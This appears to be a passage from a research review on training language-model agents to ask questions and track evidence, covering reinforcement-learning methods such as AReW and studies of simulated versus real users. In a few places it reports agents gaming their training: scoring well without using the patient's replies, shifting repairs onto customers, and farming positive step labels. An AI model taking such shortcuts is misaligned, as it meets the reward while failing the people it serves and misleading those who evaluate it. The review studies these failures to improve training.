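where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the problem. If C is close to zero, the questions can hardly improve at all. Updating has slightly better prospects because the second line also contains C itself, so an agent can learn to make more of the same evidence. This fits the small improvement in updating during training.

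The theorem also gives a minimum number of steps before the agent can leave this weak region, roughly

ln(ε / I₀) / (η · m)

Here ε is the edge of the region, I₀ is the starting value of I, and m is the larger of α and β₁ + β₂. An agent that starts at a tenth of ε needs at least 2.3/(ηm) steps to leave the region, and one that starts at a hundredth needs at least 4.6/(ηm). A "locked" agent is therefore slow to leave but not necessarily stuck permanently, although leaving can take many more steps than these minimums.

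The proof makes several assumptions. The hidden state stays fixed and determines every reply. The expected reward depends only on the agent's final probability for the truth, and changes smoothly with it. No single reply can raise the agent's belief by more than a fixed multiple of C. At any belief the agent can reach, the amount left to learn from its questions is not much more than the limit set by I. A small difference in belief at one turn has only a limited effect later. The damage from bad updates is the same whatever the agent asks.

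The last assumption is doubtful, since a confusing question can surely mislead an agent more than a clear one. The theorem also depends heavily on its limit on how much an agent can learn from a single reply. That limit comes close to assuming that an agent with poor updating overall never has a good turn, which is almost the conclusion. The theorem is best read as a precise statement of the mechanism, and experiments are needed to show that the mechanism operates.

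### When every answer is "Unknown"

In the most informative experiment, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown", changed nothing else, and compared an agent's accuracy before and after training.

| | Real answers | Every answer "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |
| Gain from training | 19.75 | 25.00 | |

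Zou and colleagues emphasize that the loss halved, but the bottom row shows that training raised the score more for an agent that learned nothing from the patient (25 points) than for one that heard real answers (about 20). The whole gain could therefore have come from better use of the opening description and the answer options. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its first judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8.

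The scores move in steps of a quarter of a point, which suggests 400 test cases and a margin of error of about 2.5 points on each score. The halving of the loss could partly be chance, but the 25-point rise is too large to be explained by chance.

These scores don't match the main results in the same paper, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 39.00 before training and 50.50 after ordinary PPO. Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. Chance could account for the gap between 39.00 and 41.25, but hardly for the gap between 50.50 and 61.00, so the agent in the "Unknown" test probably came from a different training run. It may have been trained with Zou and colleagues' remedy, which brought the same model to 61.25, although they describe it only as trained with reinforcement learning. Each row of the table compares an agent with itself, so the losses are still meaningful, but they may not show the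 effect of ordinary training.

*Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by a separate group (Wang, Gui and colleagues), similarly reports that agents' written reasoning drifts towards generic templates that depend only weakly on the input. The wording still varies, so ordinary measures of diversity don't detect the change.

### Moving credit within a conversation

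The remedy, AReW (short for advantage reweighting), labels individual steps and uses the labels to shift credit between them. A step gets +1 if it looks helpful, −1 if it looks unhelpful and 0 otherwise. AReW then changes the advantage Aₜ of step t to

Aₜ + λ · uₜ

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If a conversation has P steps labelled +1 and N steps labelled −1, then uₜ is 1/P for each +1 step, −1/N for each −1 step and 0 for the rest.

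Suppose a FloDial agent asks four questions and receives the replies "Yes", "Yes", "Unknown" and "No", which are labelled +1, +1, −1 and 0. The agent then names the wrong fault, so each question has an advantage of, say, −0.4. The correction works as follows, with λ set to 1 for simplicity.

| Reply | Label | uₜ | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
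| Yes | +1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unknown | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| No | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Ordinary training would discourage all four questions equally. AReW slightly encourages the two that were answered "Yes" and strongly discourages the one that got no useful answer.

The weights add up to zero, and the +1 steps share a total of 1 however many there are, so an agent can't increase its credit by collecting more easy +1 labels. The correction also applies only when a conversation has at least one label of each sign. This limits the effect of a flaw in the FloDial labels, which favour questions that the customer will obviously answer with "Yes". In a conversation without any "Unknown" answers, AReW gives those questions no extra credit.

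Most of the labels are based on the per-turn scores described earlier, and Zou and colleagues apply them either to questions alone or to both questions and updates. For MediQ they also tried a stricter check, in which they altered the agent's last written belief and let it choose a question again. If the new question was nearly the same, they counted the original as uninformative, since the agent would apparently have asked it whatever it believed.

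The labels don't need to be very accurate to help. Zou and colleagues calculate that the added improvement in the questions is proportional to 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the labels, weighted toward the steps that matter more. Labels that are right 75% of the time provide half the benefit of perfect ones, and labels assigned by coin flip provide none.

### What training did to the scores

The table gives the results for two small open models after 200 training steps, with untrained o4-mini for comparison. The PE-F columns show the average improvement in the estimated weights on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other columns show the percentage of successful conversations.

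| Model and training | PE-G, 2 attributes | PE-G, 3 attributes | PE-F, 8 attributes | PE-F, 6 attributes | MediQ | FloDial, easy | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, untrained | 17.1 | 21.2 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 74.7 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, outcome reward only | 24.0 | 18.3 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 50.5 | 37.3 | 21.3 |
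| Qwen, AReW on questions | 46.0 | 32.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 57.3 | 43.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, AReW on both | 49.3 | 80.3 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 61.3 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 18.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 35.3 | 24.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama, outcome reward only | 27.3 | 11.0 | 55.2 | 6.0 | 63.5 | 24.3 | 31.0 |
| Llama, AReW on questions | 49.0 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama, AReW on both | 54.7 | 77.7 | 61.3 | 54.7 | 70.8 | 44.3 | 49.0 |

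Both versions of AReW beat the outcome reward alone in all 14 combinations of model and task. Adding labels for belief updates improved results further in 11 of the 14. With AReW, the small models overtook o4-mini on every task except MediQ, which depends most on medical knowledge, and 200 training steps can't teach much of that.

The size of any single gain is less reliable. With the outcome reward alone, Llama reached 55.2 on PE-F with eight attributes but only 6.0 with six, which should be the easier version. The six-attribute training run evidently never improved much, so AReW's gain of about 50 points there partly reflects an unlucky baseline.

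Zou and colleagues also tried GRPO and GSPO, two algorithms that compare rewards across several conversations about the same case. Self-locking still occurred, and AReW still helped.

In τ²-Bench, where the agent and the customer can both act, ordinary training led the agent to a different shortcut, relying on the customer to make the repairs. The final reward is the same whether the customer follows a good diagnosis or tries every setting at the agent's request.

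### Training with wrong labels

To see how far AReW depends on good labels, Zou and colleagues flipped a share of them at random while training Qwen2.5-7B.

| Labels flipped | PE-G, 3 attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (outcome reward only) | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| 0% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |

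AReW scored higher than ordinary training at every level of noise, but its PE-G scores were erratic. The agent did much better with 20% of the labels wrong than with 10%. Extra errors are unlikely to help, so luck can apparently make two runs differ by 25 points. When 50% of the labels were wrong, they carried no information, yet the PE-G score was still 12 points above ordinary training. A single gain of that size elsewhere in the results would therefore mean little, and the consistency of the gains across 14 combinations is better evidence.

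In another test, Zou and colleagues kept only the labels from the last 40% of the turns and replaced the rest with either +1 or −1. Using +1 harmed training more, so wrongly rewarding a turn was worse than wrongly penalizing one.

A simpler way to use the labels is to add them to the reward. With no labels flipped, this scored 73.7 on three-attribute PE-G and 33.0 on hard FloDial, compared with 80.3 and 36.0 for AReW. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from having per-turn labels, and AReW's reweighting formula added a little. The formula helped more when 20% of the labels were flipped, with PE-G scores of 32.3 for the added reward and 65.0 for AReW.

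Zou and colleagues then changed 30% of the −1 labels to +1. The agent with the added reward learned to earn positive labels, ending up with about six for every negative one, compared with 1.6 under AReW. But it succeeded less often than the AReW agent (23.3% against 30.7%).

### Cutting conversations short

Zou and colleagues' earlier paper, *Reducing Belief Deviation*, addressed a related problem without labelling individual questions. An agent that loses track of the evidence often keeps asking unhelpful questions. These can lower the estimated advantage of good questions earlier in the conversation, so training discourages the questions it should reward. In failed conversations, the advantages of the early turns did drift below zero.

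The T³ method ends a practice conversation when, for several turns in a row, the agent's replies have barely shrunk the set of hypotheses that could still be true. Training then uses only the turns up to that point. Simple warning signs, such as a repeated question, worked well as triggers for ending the conversation.

Waiting more turns before cutting off a conversation lowers the risk of cutting one that was about to recover, but it also keeps more useless turns. Suppose normal progress exceeds the cutoff by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Zou and colleagues' formula then limits the chance of a wrong cut to 37% after a two-turn wait and 5% after a six-turn wait, though six turns is more than half of a ten-turn conversation.

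Across five puzzle-like tasks, including preference estimation, T³ raised scores by up to 30 points and cut the text generated in training by up to 34%. It protects the credit that good early questions receive but doesn't identify those questions, so there is little credit to protect when an agent rarely asks a good one.

### Rewarding information gain

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey et al., 2026) introduces ASIG, a method that directly rewards the information gain of each question. ASIG estimates this gain as BED-LLM does, but only during training, so the trained agent asks questions at normal speed, 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

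Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to play twenty questions, using 1,000 targets in 20 categories. The reward combined the information gain with 5 points for naming the target and a 1-point penalty for any other turn. They left the information gain out of the reward for the first half of training because the models rarely made a specific guess and had to learn to do so.

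The smaller model more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants, two categories kept out of training. The larger one gained 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. But the smaller model also began naming specific candidates earlier in the game, while the larger model's behavior hardly changed. Some of the smaller model's improvement may therefore have come from guessing sooner instead of asking better questions. Hartmann and colleagues leave the separate effects of the two rewards to future work.

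They also tested whether the skill carried over to MediQ, which the models had not trained on.

| | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy when the agent chose to answer | 50.1% | 51.8% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| Overconfidence (wrong answers it chose to give) | 36.1% | 33.4% | 20.7% | 22.2% |

The figures hardly support Hartmann and colleagues' conclusion that the skill transfers well at the smaller size. A gain of 0.9 points would be within the margin of error even on the full set of 1,273 questions, and the larger model's accuracy barely changed. Learning to split a list of animals evenly may be of little help to an agent that has to know which symptom separates two diseases.

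### Learning from better and worse questions

ALFA trains models on pairs of better and worse questions, without an outcome reward. Li and colleagues started with follow-up questions that people had asked on the r/AskDocs forum. A language model rewrote each question to be better or worse on one of six attributes: clarity, focus, whether the patient could answer, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and freedom from leading wording. Another model checked that the change had worked. Training then made the better question in each pair more likely than the worse one. In the main version, Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each attribute and averaged the models' weights.

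They compared four ways of preparing the model that writes the questions. The table gives the whole agent's accuracy on the 302 forum-based questions.

| Training of the question writer | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Pairs that differ only as "better" and "worse" | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Pairs for the six attributes (ALFA) | 87.8% | 88.1% |

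The rest of the agent stayed the same, so the gains must come from the questions it asked. The evidence for the other methods is less direct. For the larger model, ALFA cut the number of wrong answers by 56.6%, but imitation alone accounted for about four-fifths of that reduction. ALFA answered nine more of the 302 test questions correctly than imitation did.

Training on the six attributes improved accuracy more than it improved judges' ratings of the questions. GPT-4o preferred the larger ALFA model's questions to the untrained model's 65.1% of the time, and it preferred those of the model trained on plain "better" and "worse" pairs 66.1% of the time. For the smaller model, medical experts rated the two kinds of training equally. A judge's preference for a question is therefore a poor measure of whether it leads to the right answer.

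### Small models and known answers

Some of AReW's labels rely on information that a real service wouldn't have. The question labels depend on the films' attributes or the user's replies, never on the true answer. The update labels use the true answer for preference estimation, for every "Yes" or "No" in FloDial, and for MediQ when the patient has nothing to report. The agent gets no labels during testing, so its scores are fair. But a shop that knew only whether a customer was happy with a purchase couldn't compute the update labels, because they require the customer's actual preference weights.

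The version with question labels alone would be easier to use, and it beat ordinary training every time. How much the score drops without update labels varies widely. On three-attribute PE-G, Qwen scored 32.0 without them and 80.3 with them, while Llama scored 73.0 and 77.7.

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024. The theorem covers only agents that start out weak at both asking and updating, so it may not cover a reasoning model that updates as well as the one in Filbry and colleagues' protein tests. A good question would noticeably raise such a model's reward, and ordinary training could then reinforce asking good questions.

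The shortcut in the "Unknown" test depends on how much the opening description and the options give away, and a stronger model can exploit them better than a weak one. Replacing the patient's answers with "Unknown" in tests before and after training would reveal the shortcut in a model of any size, including one trained with AReW.

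## What do these tests leave out?

An agent that makes good use of a simulated patient's replies could still struggle with a real patient, who may forget or misremember details or not know which symptoms matter. Test designers exclude most of these problems on purpose, because a cooperative and consistent user makes agents easier to compare. There is now evidence of how much some of these exclusions change the scores.

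### Real people instead of simulated ones

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a short description of a medical problem and acted as if it were happening to them at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of the listed conditions counted as correct.

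Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024 and now out of date). The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also tested the models alone, and then with GPT-4o simulating the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
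|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who didn't use a language model chose the level of care about as well as people who did, and their odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

The fall from 95% to under 35% combines two losses. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, so they had often missed something in the scenario. The participants then chose from the models' suggestions, about two-thirds of which were wrong, and often chose badly. Only the first loss is relevant to asking for missing information, since in MediQ the agent gives the final answer itself. But that loss doesn't depend only on how well the models asked questions, because the participants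 decided what to tell them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later.

The simulated participants did not predict the human results. Real people were no more likely to name a relevant condition in scenarios where the simulated participants often did. For the level of care, the relationship between simulated and human results was weak. The simulated participants were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. With ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to trust the simulation.

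The gap is smaller in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer made the tasks easier than people did. They gave more details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

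Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success on retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. They also had people play the customer in 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5 with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with American participants. This difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% at those where it had succeeded three times out of five. The first difference is partly an artefact, because an agent that failed a task five times in a row had probably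 been unlucky and would do better on any rerun. That doesn't explain the second difference, though it is based on only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't measure differences between groups of speakers.

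The participants in all three studies acted out written instructions. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a description contains, but may also be frightened or in pain, so the gap could be larger or smaller with real patients.

### Making the simulated user more difficult

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests begin after someone has already turned a patient's experience into a case. MediQ's patient, for example, answers from facts that an examiner has already selected and worded. Turning experience into a case is a large part of a doctor's work, according to the paper, which cites a classic outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues. In that study, the referral letter and the patient's history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

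Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, restore some of this work in simulated psychiatric interviews. Their patients have hidden profiles covering 23 disorders. For every symptom, a model writes a sentence in advance that describes the experience in the patient's own words without naming the symptom. During the interview, the simulator answers in two steps:

1. One model call reads the whole profile and picks the single item that the question is about, or none.
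2. A second call receives only that item and the conversation so far, and writes the reply.

The second call doesn't include the rest of the profile, so the patient can't reveal the decisive symptom in answer to a vague question. If nothing matches, the patient says they're unsure or haven't noticed anything like that. Clinical psychologists who read 46 of the conversations rated their realism 4.65 out of 5 on average.

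The main comparisons all use this control, so they don't show how much it lowers scores. Results also varied with the model used as patient and judge. With GPT 5.6 Terra in both roles, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 75.9% of cases correctly, GPT 5.4 73.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, the figures were 77.4%, 69.6% and 73.6%, which reversed the order of second and third place. GPT 5.4's interviews also shrank from 15.1 turns to 10.6, so the number of questions an agent needs evidently depends a good deal on which model plays the patient.

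*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the simulated patient sound more like a person typing into a chatbot. UserLM-8B, a model trained on people's messages to ChatGPT, writes hesitant, imprecise or incomplete sentences for each item in a patient's record. During a conversation, another model only chooses among these sentences, so the patient can't invent a symptom halfway through, and doctors can check the sentences beforehand. The paper leaves testing diagnostic models to future work, so the effect on scores is unknown.

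UserLM-8B may not be the right model for simulating users. When it played a customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it expressed uncertainty in 3.0% of turns, compared with 7.3% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its task in MTDiag is simpler because it handles one symptom at a time, which may avoid the worst of these mistakes.

Simulated patients do let researchers change one habit and keep everything else the same, which would be nearly impossible with real patients. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) did this with 85 cases and five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages below come from its results for each model.

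| What the patient does | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 78.8% | |
| Speaks vaguely | 79.5% | +0.7 |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2% | +2.4 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 |
| Invents symptoms and withholds facts | 40.2% | −38.6 |

Unclear speech did no measurable harm, but the incoherent simulated patients also talked more and so revealed slightly more of the facts. A real person who is hard to follow may not reveal more. The models that asked more questions recovered more of what patients withheld.

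Each script of invented symptoms points towards a disease the patient doesn't have. For example, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo reports slurred speech, which suggests a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. An agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes honest replies would reach the wrong diagnosis too, so the 22-point loss is poor evidence of bad belief tracking. The agent would need to give some probability to the reply being false. The preference-estimation tests don't teach this, because their users always answer accurately.

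### When there is no single, fixed answer

In MediQ, FloDial and the film tasks, each conversation has one right answer, which is set before it starts and doesn't change. Each of DIPSY's patients likewise meets the criteria for one target disorder, although real patients can have two disorders or none.

Allowing for a second fault makes the search much larger. FloDial's 153 faults form 11,628 pairs, so a customer with one or two faults could be in any of 11,781 situations. If all were equally likely, the initial uncertainty would rise from 7.3 bits to 13.5, and the agent would need about 14 perfect yes/no questions instead of eight. Double faults are presumably rarer than single ones, which lowers the uncertainty. MTDiag records patients' secondary diagnoses where its sources have them, so a tester can distinguish an incomplete answer from a wrong one.

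A fault missing from the list can mislead the agent even when its arithmetic is right. Suppose the list has two equally likely faults, and the customer's replies have a 10% probability under the first and 2% under the second. Bayes' rule gives the first fault a probability of 83%, although neither fault explains the replies well. The agent could add "something else" as a third candidate with a starting probability of 10%. If the replies have a 50% probability under "something else", its probability rises to 48% and the first fault's falls to 43%. But somebody has to choose that 50% without knowing what the "something else" is.

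A further problem is that people often work out what they want while looking at what is available. *ACCORD* (2026) tests this with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, in which GPT-5.1 plays the user. Some preferences are unstated, and the user may or may not be flexible about them. Others are impossible to meet, so the agent has to report this and find out what the user would accept instead. The last kind appears only when the agent mentions a relevant feature. For example, a runner may have no opinion about carbon-fibre plates until the agent shows a shoe that has one.

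The table gives the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Appears during the conversation | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score highest partly because they earn some credit even when the agent doesn't meet them. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of the tasks. Telling the models to consider before each step whether anything was still uncertain didn't consistently improve their results. With this instruction, two of the weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns.

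The paper describes the last kind of preference as the hardest for every model in both domains, but its results support this only for shopping, where the test included only about 35 preferences of this kind. In travel, three of the five models did worse on the impossible preferences than on this kind. One likely reason for the difference is that the travel tasks offer about 14 options per booking, while the shop has over a million products, so an agent booking travel is far more likely to come across the feature that matters.

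However, these preferences are in the simulated user's script from the start rather than formed during the conversation, and the user is instructed not to reveal them until the agent mentions the feature. This keeps the scoring exact, but a real runner might look at the carbon-fibre plate and not care. *ACCORD* relaxes the rule that an agent can learn anything by asking directly, but its hidden state is as fixed as in the film tasks.

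### What questions and mistakes cost

Most of the scores described so far, including information gain, treat every question as equally cheap and every wrong answer as equally bad. To include the consequences, let L(a, s) be the loss from final decision a when the truth is s, and let c(q) be the price of question q. The value of asking is then

V(q) = minₐ Σ b(s) · L(a, s) − Σ P(o) · minₐ Σ b′(s) · L(a, s) − c(q)

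The first term is the expected loss if the agent makes the best decision now. The second is the expected loss if it receives the reply o, updates its belief from b to b′, and then makes the best decision.

MTDiag includes a patient whose three-week headache is caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to permanent blindness if untreated. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 48% to tension headache, 48% to migraine and 4% to arteritis. It can send the patient home with advice or refer them urgently. The loss is 100 for sending home a patient with arteritis, 0 for sending home anyone else, and 5 for a referral whatever the cause. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) If the agent asks no further questions, the expected loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4 for sending the patient home and 5 for a referral, so it should send them home.

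The agent could ask whether light makes the headache worse. In this example, everyone with migraine says yes, nobody with a tension headache does, and half of those with arteritis do. The agent could instead ask whether the jaw hurts when chewing, which in this example happens only with arteritis.

| Question | Information gain | Expected loss afterwards | Value before the question's price |
|---|---|---|---|
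| None | | 4.0 | |
| Light | 0.96 bits | 4.0 | 0 |
| Jaw, if every arteritis patient has the pain | 0.24 bits | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Jaw, if half of them have it | 0.10 bits | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The question about light almost settles whether the patient has migraine or a tension headache, but the probability of arteritis stays at 4% after either answer, and the patient goes home regardless. The question about the jaw usually gets the expected "no", which adds little information, but a rare "yes" changes the decision and may save the patient's sight. An agent with plenty of turns can ask both. The choice matters when turns are limited. It also matters in training, because a reward for information gain alone would favour the question about light.

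Ask2Decide, described in the first section, scores questions by their effect on a decision. Chouayfati and colleagues propose a Harm Index for errors, with separate categories for recommending a harmful treatment, delaying urgent care and omitting essential advice. Mistaking arteritis for a tension headache would count as delaying urgent care. The index sorts errors by kind but doesn't measure how many wasted questions would be worth accepting to avoid one.

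*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that charges the agent for gathering evidence. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations, with no list of diagnoses to choose from. The agent starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order medical tests or give its diagnosis. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions. Each medical test has a price from a US health system's 2023 list.

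In Nori and colleagues' benchmark, a language model with access to the case supplies the findings. If the agent requests a test that the original doctors never performed, the model makes up a plausible result. At first it replied that the result was unavailable, but this hinted that the agent was on the wrong track. Agents still get that hint in MediQ and FloDial. Doctors checked 508 of the model's replies, real and made up, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

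The researchers also built an orchestrator that has one model play a panel of five doctors. One member keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for contrary evidence, and a third objects to expensive tests that add little.

| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
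| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. For comparison, 21 general physicians scored 19.9% at $2,963 on the 56 newest cases, but they could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and they would normally refer many such patients to a specialist.

The panel matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost, which means much of what o3 ordered on its own was unnecessary. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and spent $795 to reach the correct diagnosis.

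This still measures what a diagnosis costs but not how much it helps the patient. Removing the panel's budget raised accuracy by two points and the cost by $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Two points is only six cases, so even that gain may be due to chance. Whether the cost is too high depends on what those diagnoses would change for the patients, but the test counts every wrong answer alike. Questions within a visit are also free, so an agent has no reason to ask two good ones instead of thirty mediocre ones. Every patient in these cases is seriously ill, so the test can't show how often an agent would wrongly diagnose a healthy person.

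### Does the skill carry over?

Evidence that skill on one test carries over to another is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues' training on the game twenty questions barely changed accuracy on MediQ. Model rankings are more stable between closely related tests. The five models in *ACCORD* finished in nearly the same order in shopping and travel, except that DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook GPT-5.1 in travel. The similar rankings could reflect general ability as much as any particular skill at asking.

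Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Most of MediQ's cases come from the same exam, so its full-information score is probably no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help.

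The model that did best on its own did not do best in conversation with people. Given the whole scenario, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases and Command R+ in 90.8%. With people, Command R+ mentioned one most often, in 73.2% of conversations, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3. The margins of error are about six points, so this reversal may be chance, but there is no sign that the first ranking predicted the second.

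The customer-service studies can't show whether tests with simulated users rank agents correctly, because each study tested only one agent with people. A simulator that added ten points to every agent's score would still identify the best one. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.

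How agents rank could also depend on who judges success. In one study, people judged 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Some of them were probably mistaken, since customers can't see the company's database. But the check sometimes gives a zero to an agent that correctly explains why company policy forbids a request, the same score it gives an agent that botches one.
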